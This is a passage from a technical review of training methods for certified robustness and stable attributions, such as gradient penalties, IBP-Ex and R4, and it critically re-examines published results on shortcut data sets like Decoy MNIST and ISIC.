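Levine and Feizi reported in 2020 that voting over parts of the image certified up to 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against a 5 × 5 patch, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.8%. PatchCleanser reported 62.1% certified accuracy and 83.9% ordinary accuracy for a patch covering 2% of the image on ImageNet, a much harder data set with 1,000 classes. In 2023, Saha and colleagues trained networks on images covered by especially harmful masks, which raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% for a 3% patch. CertMask, from 2025, uses one round of masks instead of two and reports improvements over PatchCleanser of up to 13.4%.

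### The attribution map remains uncertified

Sufficient explanations and patch defences certify the prediction but not the attribution map. In the two-input network, {x₁} is a minimal sufficient explanation at ε = 2.5, because x₂ can't change the prediction. But the gradient can change from (2, 0) to (1, 0.5) as x₂ varies.

With double masking, a patch that fails to change the prediction may still dominate the heatmap of the unmasked image. Computing the heatmap with the patch hidden would prevent this, but when the predictions under all 36 masks agree, the defence does not identify which mask covers the patch.

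## Training a model so that the certificates hold

No verifier can certify that a network ignores the hospital token if the network relies on it. Even if the network does ignore the token, the proof can fail if the bounds are too loose. Training can help with both problems. The usual approach adds a loss term that grows with the influence of the masked features or with the width of the bounds, so the network learns to keep this term small while it learns the task.

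*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) notes that explanation tools can help to identify models that are right for the wrong reasons, but cannot correct the problems they reveal.

In the formulas below, θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct class, and ℓ(f(x), y) for the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the network is confident and correct. Each formula gives the contribution of one training image.

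### The gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues penalise the masked part of the input gradient:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m⊙∇f(x)‖² + β‖θ‖²

The numbers λ and β set the strength of the two penalties, and the last term is weight decay. Reducing the masked gradient requires differentiating it with respect to the weights. Heo and colleagues report that this made training on ISIC take 2.3 times as long as ordinary training.

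The penalty depends only on the slope at x. Suppose the output varies with the masked feature x₂ as cos(2πx₂), and x₂ is a whole number in every training image. The slope is zero at all of these images, so the penalty is zero too. But moving x₂ by 0.5 changes the output from 1 to −1.

A limit M on curvature would rule this out. When the slope at x is zero, the second-order bound given earlier limits the change in output to Mε²/2. For the cosine, M is about 39, so the limit at ε = 0.5 is 4.9. If M were 1, it would be 0.125. The gradient penalty can therefore support a certificate only when combined with a proven value of M.

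A smoothed version of the penalty, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, can still miss a dependence on the masked region. In the two-input network, the slope along x₂ is 0.5 when x₂ > 2 and −0.5 when x₂ < −2, so it averages to zero under noise that is symmetric around x₂ = 0.

Heo and colleagues argue more formally that the gradient penalty needs a smooth function. Their Theorem 1 concerns a Gaussian process, a method that fits a function by assuming that its values at nearby inputs are similar. A length scale determines how far apart inputs can be and still have similar values. The theorem assumes two features, of which x₂ is the shortcut, and a fitted function with zero slope along x₂ at every training point. Let s be the expected value of one over the squared length scale, so that a small s means very smooth functions. Then changing x₂ by δ changes the output by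 at least an amount proportional to sδ.

The conclusion is plausible, but the theorem can't be true for every data set. If all the training labels are zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere, so it never changes, however large s is. The stated lower bound omits constants that depend on the labels. The proof also assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance along x₂ to every training point, which excludes any change that starts at a training image. It also treats a matrix computed from the length scales as fixed when averaging over them. The cosine is simpler evidence that the penalty needs smoothness, although it shows only what can go wrong.

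### Training on changed inputs

Heo and colleagues instead train the network to classify correctly after the worst permitted change:

ℓ(f(x), y) + α × max over |ξᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + m⊙ξ), y)

Finding the exact maximum is too hard for most networks, so they test three replacements:

- **Avg-Ex** adds Gaussian noise to the masked features and averages the loss over several noisy copies. The average is usually well below the maximum.
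- **PGD-Ex** searches for the worst change with projected gradient descent, using seven steps. The result is a lower bound on the maximum.
- **IBP-Ex** uses interval bounds to compute an upper bound on the maximum.

For IBP-Ex, the program combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. The loss for this combination is at least as large as the loss at any permitted input, even if no single input produces all these scores.

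If this training loss is below 0.693 for an image, the ln 2 test described earlier certifies the prediction, because the correct class stays ahead even with the worst combination of scores. The certificate holds for that image, that radius and the weights used in the calculation. A low average loss does not certify every image. If 99 digit images have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is about 0.15, but these bounds do not certify the last image.

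The interval bounds are often very loose at the start of training, so Heo and colleagues follow the usual schedule of raising ε gradually from zero to its final value. The certificate itself has to be computed with the final weights at the final ε.

All three losses depend on whether the changed image still gets the right answer, so they can be small even if the network uses the masked region heavily. The earlier classifier that picks the digit with the nearest swatch shade has this property at a small radius. For this reason, and because searches and bounds both have trouble with many masked features, Heo and colleagues also combine the losses with the gradient penalty. For example, IBP-Ex with the penalty is

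ℓ(f(x), y) + α × (interval loss) + λ‖m⊙∇f(x)‖²

On Decoy MNIST training images, the median length of the masked gradient was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex. But the median ratio of the masked gradient to the core gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with IBP-Ex. Apparently, the gradient penalty weakened the response to the digit as well as to the decoy, while IBP-Ex left both strong. Combining the two methods kept both the length of the masked gradient and the ratio low.

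### A theorem about coverage

Theorem 2 concerns robust training in the same Gaussian process setting. It limits the change in output to

2C × s × d × F,

where d is the largest distance along x₂ from any input to its nearest training point, F is the largest output, and C measures coverage. The theorem counts an input as covered if its loss is below some small threshold φ. C is then the largest distance along x₂ from any input to its nearest covered input.

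With s = 1, d = 2, F = 1 and C = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.4. Halving either C or s lowers this to 0.2, so smoothness still matters, although good coverage can compensate for a rougher function. Heo and colleagues do not measure C for a trained network, which would require knowing the loss at every possible input. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Learning from Explanations* (2023), states more explicitly that the upper bounds apply if the training data cover the input domain well enough.

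The theorem also needs two corrections. First, it implies that the output cannot change at all when C = 0. But with a squared loss and φ = 0.01, each covered output may differ from its label by almost 0.1, so two outputs with the same label may differ by almost 0.2. Second, the nearest covered input may have a different x₁. If the network fits the data well for every x₂ but only at x₁ = 0, then C = 0, although we know nothing about the output at other values of x₁. The distance should be to the nearest covered input with the same core features.

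If the interval loss of IBP-Ex at x is below φ, every input in B(x) is covered, so there is no need to estimate coverage inside that box.

### Penalising the largest masked gradient

Ghitu and colleagues call their method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". They keep the idea of a gradient penalty but apply it throughout the masked perturbation set:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × max over permitted ξ of ‖m⊙∇f(x + m⊙ξ)‖

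The maximum is δ*, the smallest valid masked gradient bound. For the cosine at ε = 0.5, it is 2π (about 6.3), so the new penalty detects the dependence that the slope at x misses. If δ* is small enough relative to the margin, it also certifies the prediction, as the earlier section on δ* showed.

Three methods again approximate the maximum. Rand-R4 computes gradients at k random permitted inputs, which takes k forward and k backward passes per image. Adv-R4 searches for the maximum with projected gradient descent. Only Cert-R4 computes an upper bound, because it uses the interval backward pass.

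However, the image versions of all three algorithms penalise the change in the gradient, ‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖, whereas the objective penalises its size. This is the same mix-up discussed earlier for the interval method. A linear model's gradient is constant, so the algorithms add no penalty for such a model, however strongly it relies on the masked features.

A network could use the shortcut in Decoy MNIST in the same way. It can find the digit whose shade aⱼ is nearest to the observed shade t by choosing the largest score −(t − aⱼ)². The term −t² is the same for every class, so the scores 2aⱼt − aⱼ² give the same answer. These are linear in t, so their gradients are constant. If f is a class score, the formulas for the three algorithms would therefore allow a network to rely completely on the swatch.

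This makes it hard to explain the good results on Decoy MNIST from these formulas alone. The experiments may have penalised the size of the gradient, or differentiated a log-probability or the training loss, whose gradient can change even when the scores are linear. The text versions do use the gradient's size, which suggests it was the intended quantity. It is worth checking which quantity the released code computes before reusing it.

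The correction is easy for Cert-R4 because the program can penalise the largest possible size of the masked gradient, which follows directly from the interval bounds it already computes.

Adv-R4 as written has two further problems. First, the search starts at x, where the change in the gradient is zero, its lowest possible value. The derivative there does not indicate which way to move, and common software returns zero. A random starting point would solve this. Second, a ReLU network's class scores have zero second derivatives except at the kinks, so the search gets no direction even from a random starting point. Differentiating a log-probability instead gives useful second derivatives, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear.

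### Many small weights

For a linear model with masked weights w, R4 and training on changes in the output are equivalent if the masked change has a Euclidean length of at most ε. The largest change in output is then exactly ε‖w‖, so penalising it is the same as penalising ‖w‖, apart from a factor that λ can absorb. Ghitu and colleagues use the √k factor in their Proposition 2 to argue that R4 controls linear models better, but as shown earlier, that factor comes from a loose step in the proof.

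For example, 16 masked weights of 0.1 each give ‖w‖ = 0.4. At ε = 0.5, the largest change in output is 0.2. Dividing that by ε gives 0.4 again, with no extra factor for the number of features.

The number of masked features does matter in Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues, which analyses Avg-Ex. Suppose a linear model estimates y from D irrelevant features and one relevant feature. In the training data, each irrelevant feature equals y exactly, while the relevant feature is y plus noise with variance 1/K. Avg-Ex adds noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature.

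The best estimate weights each feature by one over its variance, so each irrelevant feature gets weight 1/(K + D) and the relevant feature gets K/(K + D). For K = 10 this gives:

| Irrelevant features D | Weight on the relevant feature | Total weight on irrelevant features | Length of the masked gradient | Largest change in output at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

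The noise on 90 features mostly averages out, so the model can rely almost entirely on them without much loss. The training objective also includes the loss on the unchanged input, which the proof omits. Including it with equal weight lowers the relevant feature's weight further, to 0.33 for D = 10 and 0.05 for D = 90.

The masked gradient shrinks while the model's reliance on the masked features grows, so the gradient penalty has the same weakness. With a linear model and a squared loss, noise of variance σ² adds exactly σ²‖m⊙w‖² to the average loss, which is the gradient penalty with λ = σ². In this case, combining the two methods would be equivalent to using a larger λ, so the benefit of combining them on Decoy MNIST must come from nonlinear effects.

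R4's penalty isn't squared, but it also weakens as the weight spreads over more features. In this example with λ = 1, the irrelevant features get no weight for D = 10 but a total weight of 0.47 for D = 90. This contradicts the claim in Ghitu et al. that R4 limits the weight on irrelevant features even when there are many of them.

The proposition doesn't apply to exact worst-case training over a box, although Heo and colleagues treat it as a general drawback of robust training in high dimensions. In exact training, the permitted changes can move the output by ε times the sum of the absolute masked weights, and spreading the same total over more features doesn't reduce it. At ε = 1, the irrelevant features get no weight, whatever D is. Interval bounds are exact for a linear model, so IBP-Ex would find the same solution. Having many masked features causes a different problem in deep networks,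 where searches become less reliable and bounds looser.

The remedy for a gradient penalty is to use the sum of the absolute values of the masked entries instead of their Euclidean length. With K = 10, any λ above 0.2 then gives the irrelevant features zero weight for every D. This sum also gives the tightest limit on the prediction over a box.

### Weight decay

Weight decay limits how quickly the output can change in every direction. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, input weights W and output weights v, and let ‖W‖² be the sum of the squared input weights. Then

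|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ‖v‖‖W‖‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ½(‖v‖² + ‖W‖²)‖x′ − x‖.

Apart from the offsets, weight decay penalises exactly the sum in brackets. In the two-input network, ‖v‖² = 2 and ‖W‖² = 2.5, so the output changes by at most 2.25 per unit of distance. With a margin of 1.5 at x = (1, 0), this bound certifies the prediction up to a radius of about 0.67. IBP certifies it up to a radius of 1.5, and CROWN certifies it at every radius.

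The limit needs no mask and holds everywhere, but a network with a small limit must also respond slowly to changes in the core features, so strong weight decay can make it less accurate. Heo and colleagues say that only overall smoothness can be imposed on deep networks, because these networks have no separate smoothness parameters for each feature.

The exception is a mask that is always in the same place. A fully connected network then has separate first-layer weights for the masked pixels, and training can penalise those weights alone. For the two-input network, using only the weights on x₂ lowers the limit from 2.25 to 1 and raises the certified radius to 1.5. If a token can appear anywhere, the weights that process it also have to process relevant features in other images.

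Heo and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the masked gradient is zero at the training points, and claim that the output changes by an amount proportional to (‖v‖² + ‖W‖²) times the distance. Their proof gives only an upper limit, so the output can change by less. In the two-input network, for example, the masked gradient is zero at x, and the output stays constant until |x₂| reaches 2. By the formula above, the upper limit holds even without a gradient penalty.

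Ghitu and colleagues suspected that much of the benefit attributed to masks came from weight decay, so they varied the strength of the weight decay on Decoy MNIST. The gradient penalty, IBP-Ex, their combination and Adv-R4 all worked best near one particular strength, though Adv-R4 was somewhat less sensitive to it. Cert-R4 worked about equally well at every strength, as long as it had some masks.

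The pattern was less clear on Decoy DERM. The researchers warn that weight decay adds up over all the weights, so in a large network it can outweigh the mask term and leave the masks with little or no effect on training.

### Curvature, smooth activations and the learning rate

As the cosine example suggests, another approach is to reduce curvature throughout the network. This should also make attribution maps more stable, because the second derivatives determine how fast the input gradient changes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) compares several ways to do this, including simply raising the learning rate.

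Training with a large learning rate tends to end in flatter regions of the loss. Suppose the loss near a minimum is hθ²/2, where θ is a single weight and h is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, so the weight approaches the minimum only if h is below 2/η. If h is above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. The limit is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 for a rate of 0.1.

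This argument concerns curvature with respect to the weights, but a change in the weights can often reproduce the effect of a change in the input. The first layer computes W₁x for an image x. Adding ξ to the image changes the result by W₁ξ, as does adding W₁ξxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weights. If the loss on an image is flat with respect to the first layer's weights, it is therefore fairly flat with respect to the image, unless W₁ is large compared with x.

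Mehrpanah and colleagues extend this relationship to all layers. They prove that, under certain conditions and up to approximation, a larger learning rate does not increase the expected curvature with respect to the input. One condition is that a ratio comparing the sizes of each layer's inputs, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises. Another is that the loss has continuous second derivatives, which ReLU networks do not satisfy. The result compares averages and gives no numerical limit for a particular image.

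They tested the idea on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. An attack looked for a small change to the image that would turn the gradient map in a different direction while changing the log-probabilities as little as possible. The sensitivity measure is close to 0 if the direction of the map hardly changes, and at most about 2. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Training method | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
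|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that keep the loss low when they change slightly. The paper calls the input-gradient penalty "explicit curvature regularization", but its formula penalises the size of the gradient, not the second derivatives. It is Ross and colleagues' penalty with every feature masked. The penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long as ordinary training, whereas raising the learning rate added almost no time.

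Switching to a smooth activation after training gave perfectly stable maps, but accuracy was no better than chance. A network with constant output satisfies any limit on its gradient, so stability is useful only if the network also remains accurate.

These sensitivities come from attacks, so they are lower bounds on the worst case and do not certify anything. The attacks could also change the whole image, not only a masked region. A network with less curvature may be easier to certify, but the study did not test this.

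The benefit also did not reliably extend to maps of a transformer's attention. Larger learning rates can concentrate the attention on fewer parts of the image, so a small change in the image can move more of the attention. Replacing the usual normalised attention with an unnormalised version helped, though the result depended strongly on the activation function. Ordinary pretrained weights do not fit this modified network.

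### Training for a stable core attribution

None of the mask-based objectives above prevents changes in the core attributions, which can move even if the masked gradient stays at zero. An objective for the full attribution certificate has to include the core entries:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × (sum over all features i of Uᵢ − Lᵢ)

The limits Lᵢ and Uᵢ come from the interval backward pass when only the masked features vary. Wicker and colleagues used this kind of penalty with every feature varying. Restricting the changes to the mask requires only a smaller starting box. The penalty makes the map stable but does not reduce a constant reliance on the token, so it should be combined with a penalty on the size of the masked gradient.

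### A new certificate for every input

**A certificate for a training image does not apply to a new image, even when the network's weights stay fixed.** For the two-input network at x = (1, 0) and ε = 1, the IBP floor on the margin is 0.5, and the attribution certificate holds with τ = 0. At x = (0.3, 0), the margin is 0.1 and the network still predicts class A, but the IBP floor at ε = 1 is −0.5. So IBP can't certify the prediction, even though the prediction is safe. The attribution certificate with τ = 0 is false at this input, because the gradient changes from (2, 0) to (1, 0.5) when x₂ exceeds 0.6.

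Each new patient's X-ray needs its own mask and its own bounds. The bounds are computed for the class that the network predicts, because the correct class is unknown. Fine-tuning or compressing the network changes its weights, so all the bounds must be recomputed. Training can make these calculations more likely to succeed.

The choice of objective also depends on the size of the network. Heo and colleagues used IBP-Ex on networks with seven layers, although they advise using fewer than four. The seven-layer network that Ghitu and colleagues trained with Cert-R4 on plant images has about 178 million weights and offsets, nearly all of them in one fully connected layer. Depth therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. Cert-R4's accuracy also dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers.

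The times below for the gradient penalty, PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex are Heo and colleagues' measurements on ISIC, relative to ordinary training. They describe IBP-Ex as ten times as fast as PGD-Ex, but by their measurements it is about twice as fast. Adding the gradient penalty raises the time to 3.5 times that of ordinary training for IBP-Ex and 7.0 times for PGD-Ex. A separate verifier can be run after any of these methods, so the third column lists only what the bounds used in training can prove when recomputed for the input in question.

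| Objective | Quantity it limits | Certificate from its own bounds | Cost | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Masked gradient at the training image | None | 2.3 times ordinary training | Up to ResNet-18 and the language model BERT |
| Avg-Ex | Average loss under masked noise | None | One extra pass per noisy copy | Seven layers |
| PGD-Ex | Worst loss that the attack finds | None | 4.9 times ordinary training | Up to ResNet-18 |
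| IBP-Ex | Upper bound on the worst loss | Prediction | 2.2 times ordinary training | Seven layers |
| Rand-R4 and Adv-R4, using gradient size | Largest masked gradient found | None | Several gradient calculations per image | Up to ResNet-18 and BERT |
| Cert-R4, using gradient size | Upper bound on the masked gradient | Prediction, if the bound is small enough for the margin | Bounds take up to four times a forward and backward pass | Seven layers |
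| Gaps between gradient limits | Change in the whole map | Attribution | About four forward passes for the bounds | Small convolutional networks, without masks |
| Weight decay | Overall size of the weights | Prediction, usually at a very small radius | Almost none | Any size |
| Larger learning rate | Average curvature | None | Almost none | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 |

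## What the experiments show

Heo et al. and Ghitu et al. judge their training methods mainly by worst-group accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer gives the right answer. This shows whether a network still relies on the shortcut on those images. It doesn't prove that a prediction holds for every permitted change to the masked region, so we also need to check what the trained networks' bounds could certify.

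### Combining robust training with the gradient penalty

Heo and colleagues used four data sets. Their version of Decoy MNIST has ten groups, one for each digit. Plant has two groups, healthy and diseased leaves, and its test images have the background replaced by the average pixel value. ISIC has three groups: benign lesions with a coloured patch, benign lesions without one, and cancers. The fourth data set, a subset of Salient ImageNet, has six classes and about 600 images.

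The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
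| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex each classify less than half of the worst group correctly, but together they reach 95%. The gains are smaller on real photographs, where adding the penalty to IBP-Ex improves results by 6.3 points on Plant and 1.0 on ISIC, and the ISIC gain is within the spread. Adding the penalty to PGD-Ex on Plant loses 1.8 points, although Heo and colleagues say that the combined methods beat their components on every data set.

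The ISIC averages also obscure a drop in accuracy on cancers. With ordinary training, the network recognised 79.6% of cancers and 55.9% of benign lesions without a patch. With PGD-Ex and the penalty, it recognised 70.4% of cancers and 69.6% of those benign lesions. Worst-group accuracy therefore improved, but the share of missed cancers rose from about 20% to 30%. The spreads for cancers are 6.6 and 4.1 points, so the size of this loss is uncertain, but all the mask-based methods lowered accuracy on cancers. A clinic would probably not accept missing more cancers just because the worst group did better.

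A further test on Plant added random noise to the background. From the weakest noise to the strongest, worst-group accuracy fell from 67.2% to 50.8% for PGD-Ex with the penalty, and from 43.5% to 22.0% for ordinary training. The combined method helped, but many of its predictions still depended on the background, and no certificate covering this noise could be valid for those images.

### Penalising the gradient over the whole box

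Ghitu and colleagues compared their three R4 methods with the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex. These are their worst-group accuracies, again with standard deviations over runs:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.39 ± 1.7 | 48.39 ± 0.0 | 52.53 ± 10.0 | 51.66 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.43 ± 5.9 | 68.32 ± 8.8 | 64.80 ± 20.6 | 63.00 ± 4.1 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.65 ± 4.2 | 67.47 ± 9.6 | 72.44 ± 21.2 | 69.62 ± 11.7 |
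| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 88.05 ± 1.9 | 70.13 ± 5.6 | 75.97 ± 5.1 | 70.91 ± 2.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.92 ± 1.4 | 69.47 ± 0.4 | 66.45 ± 29.2 | 78.15 ± 4.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.51 ± 1.2 | 70.47 ± 1.3 | 79.20 ± 5.7 | 66.65 ± 1.9 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.70 ± 0.4 | 78.11 ± 4.9 | 82.25 ± 1.1 | 71.52 ± 9.2 |

Cert-R4, which uses interval bounds on the gradient, has the highest accuracy on the first three data sets. On Decoy MNIST it is 6.7 points more accurate than IBP-Ex with the penalty, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. On Plant the gap is 6.3 points, but the results for IBP-Ex with the penalty vary by about 5 points between runs.

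On ISIC, Cert-R4 was only 0.6 points ahead of the older method, with a spread of 9.2. Rand-R4, which samples random changes, did best there but did worse than IBP-Ex on Plant, so it has no general advantage. Rand-R4 has higher means than Cert-R4 on both ISIC measures, although Ghitu and colleagues say that Cert-R4 is best on all but one of the eight measures for these data sets (average and worst-group accuracy on each).

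Some of the spreads can't be right if the worst-group figures are what they appear to be. On Plant, Rand-R4 has an average accuracy over the groups of 67.23 ± 8.2 and a worst-group accuracy of 66.45 ± 29.2. The worst group can't score above the average in any run. Since the two means differ by only 0.78 points, the two accuracies must have been close in nearly every run, and their spreads should be similar. With two groups, the worst-group spread could not exceed about 15 for any number of runs.

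A likely explanation is that 66.45 is the mean accuracy of whichever group did worse overall, not of each run's worst group. The network may have favoured healthy leaves in some runs and diseased leaves in others. If so, the two groups would typically differ by around 40 points within a run, and each run's worst group would probably average nearer 50% than 66%. The same conflict appears for several methods on Decoy DERM, including Cert-R4. It matters little for Cert-R4 on Plant, where both spreads are small.

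### Comparing the two papers

Heo and colleagues reported 95.0% on Decoy MNIST for IBP-Ex with the penalty, and Ghitu and colleagues reported 94.7% for Cert-R4. These figures are not comparable because the two papers used the name Decoy MNIST for different data sets.

In the first paper, the decoy fills half of the image and may be on either side of the digit. In the second, it is a small grey patch in one corner. Heo and colleagues enlarged the decoy because every method had done equally well on an earlier version. The choice of decoy matters a lot, as the gradient penalty scored 46.2% with the large one and 85.4% with the small one. The first paper also used a deeper network, while the second used one with a single hidden layer of 512 units.

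IBP-Ex with the penalty scored 95.0% on what should be the harder data set and 88.1% on the easier one, a difference that is hard to explain by the size of the decoy. The shallower network or different settings could be responsible. Until someone runs both methods on the same images with equal tuning, it is unclear how much of Cert-R4's lead comes from its objective.

There is a similar question about the results on Plant. The older method scored 80.1% in the first paper and 75.97% in the second, so Cert-R4 leads by 6.3 points against the second score but only 2.2 against the first. The two papers used nearly the same network, but they may have split the data and computed worst-group accuracy differently. Ghitu and colleagues also left out PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty, which had the highest worst-group accuracy on two of the three data sets in the earlier table.

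### Low fragility and high accuracy

If stable gradients help a network ignore shortcuts, networks with lower gradient fragility κ (the average width of the certified gradient intervals) should have higher worst-group accuracy. This holds on Decoy MNIST, where κ is 497 with ordinary training, 4.35 with the gradient penalty and 0.93 with Cert-R4, and accuracy rises in almost exactly that order.

The ISIC results do not follow this pattern. The core column gives κ when the core features vary and the masked ones stay fixed.

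| Training on ISIC | κ, masked region | κ, core region | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.45 | 51.66 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0017 | 0.002 | 63.00 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 2.88 | 3.06 | 70.91 |
| Rand-R4 | 1.39 | 1.6 | 78.15 |
| Adv-R4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 66.65 |
| Cert-R4 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 71.52 |

The gradient penalty has a κ more than 800 times smaller than Rand-R4's, but its accuracy is 15 points lower. Even ordinary training has a lower κ than Cert-R4.

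Across the paper's eight training methods, the rank correlation between κ and accuracy is −0.98 on Decoy MNIST, −0.55 on Decoy DERM, −0.60 on Plant and +0.60 on ISIC. A value of −1 means that a lower κ always goes with higher accuracy, and +1 means that it always goes with lower accuracy. With only eight methods, correlations of about 0.6 could easily arise by chance, so only the Decoy MNIST result clearly supports a link between lower κ and higher accuracy.

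Ghitu and colleagues attribute the gradient penalty's result on ISIC to the network being insensitive to both masked and core features, and therefore learning poorly from either. Such insensitivity can produce a low κ, so a low κ alone does not show that a method succeeded. But a network that ignored its whole input would give every image the same class and have 0% accuracy on some group. This one has 63% accuracy on its worst group, so it must respond to some of its input. Its output scores may just be on a very small scale. If the margins shrank along with the gradients, the network is no easier to certify. Reporting the margins with κ would show whether this happened.

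On Decoy MNIST, the ratio of masked to core κ is 0.024 for Cert-R4 and 0.321 for Adv-R4. Most of this difference comes from the core κ, which is about six times higher for Cert-R4 (39.4 compared with 6.3). The masked κ is about half as large (0.93 compared with 2.0). Ghitu and colleagues take the lower ratio as a sign that the network learns from the digit. The accuracy supports this, but the higher core κ also means that small changes to the digit may alter its attribution map more.

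### What the reported bounds could certify

An interval of width w always contains a number of size at least w/2. The gradient intervals must therefore allow the output to change by at least

k × ε × κ/2

when k masked values can each change by ε. This is the best case, in which every interval is centred on zero. If the intervals lie to one side of zero, the limit on the output change is larger, and so less useful.

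For Cert-R4 on Plant, κ is 89.4. The sizes of the network's layers imply images at least 210 pixels wide, which have over 130,000 colour values. If half of these belong to the background, k is about 66,000. Take f to be the margin and let pixels run from 0 to 1. Changing every background value by just one grey level (1/255) then gives

66,000 × (1/255) × 44.7 ≈ 11,600.

With two classes, a margin of 10 means that the network assigns its answer a probability of 99.995%. Even a prediction with that margin could be certified only for a radius of less than a thousandth of a grey level. Cert-R4's κ on Plant is much better than the 4,011 of ordinary training, but these intervals can't certify a prediction against any visible change to the background.

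This calculation does not prove that the Plant predictions are unsafe. κ is an average, so some images may have much narrower intervals. Ghitu and colleagues don't state the radius they used to compute κ, and a smaller radius would narrow the intervals. Bounding the margin directly with IBP or CROWN might certify predictions that the gradient intervals can't.

Decoy MNIST is more promising. With κ = 0.93 and a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, the formula gives 7.4 even if each pixel can take any value from black to white (ε = 1). A network's margin could exceed that. But the real limit could be well above 7.4, because κ does not include any constant reliance on the patch.

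### No certified share

Neither paper reports the share of test images with a certified prediction. Wicker and colleagues reported the share with certified attribution maps, but they did not use masks.

Accuracy gives only an upper bound on the share of images with a certified correct prediction, because the certificate also covers the original image, which the network must therefore classify correctly. For Cert-R4 on Decoy MNIST, at most about 94.7% of the worst group could have such a certificate. The true share might be anywhere from zero to that figure.

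This omission is especially surprising for IBP-Ex, because its training computes the necessary bounds at every step. Computing them again with the final weights for each test image would take about as long as running the network twice. This would give a count of correct and certified predictions at a stated radius, which could be broken down by group.

An exact test is also practical on the corner-patch version of Decoy MNIST. If the patch always has a uniform shade, each test image has 256 possible versions, so checking all of them for 10,000 images takes 2.56 million runs of a very small network. This would show how many predictions never change with the shade of the patch, but it would not cover patterned patches.

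### Weight decay and depth

In the weight-decay experiments described in the last section, Ghitu and colleagues also varied the share of masks. On Decoy MNIST, this did not change the accuracy of the gradient penalty, IBP-Ex, their combination or Adv-R4, even with no masks.

In the main results, ordinary training without weight decay scored 22.4% on the worst group, and the gradient penalty with weight decay scored 85.4%. If removing the masks makes no difference to the second result, the masks can't explain the gap. Weight decay alone could produce most of the gap on this data set. The comparison lacks a fair baseline, which would be ordinary training with well-tuned weight decay.

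Heo and colleagues included this baseline. For ordinary training, they chose the weight decay that worked best on validation images, but worst-group accuracy on their version of Decoy MNIST was only 10.5%. For the gradient penalty, they tuned both weight decay and the strength of the penalty, and reached 46.2%. When they varied only the strength of the penalty in a separate test, the highest accuracy was 36.2%, so weight decay may account for part of the gain.

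Cert-R4's performance on Decoy MNIST is the most convincing evidence that the masks themselves help, because it didn't depend on weight decay and fell sharply without masks. On Decoy DERM, Cert-R4 was more sensitive to these settings, while the gradient penalty and its combination with IBP-Ex varied little.

Cert-R4 did less well in the experiments that varied network depth, performing well only at the depth for which it had been tuned. For Decoy MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of hidden layers and kept 512 units in each. For Decoy DERM, they added or removed one convolutional and one fully connected layer at a time. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 held up better than the older methods, in some cases leading by up to 40 points in worst-group accuracy, as with the three-layer network on Decoy MNIST.

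Its κ, however, stayed close to zero at every depth. Training still narrowed the gradient intervals, but the network no longer classified well. Ghitu and colleagues suggest relaxing the gradient requirement during training to recover some accuracy. They also say they are very sure, because κ is low, that noise in the masked features will never make the network misclassify. That conclusion also requires a limit on the size of the gradient and a large enough margin.

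### Larger networks

Ghitu and colleagues did not run Cert-R4 or IBP-Ex on their two largest networks, the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model BERT. All the evidence at this scale comes from sampling and attacks, which provide no upper bound.

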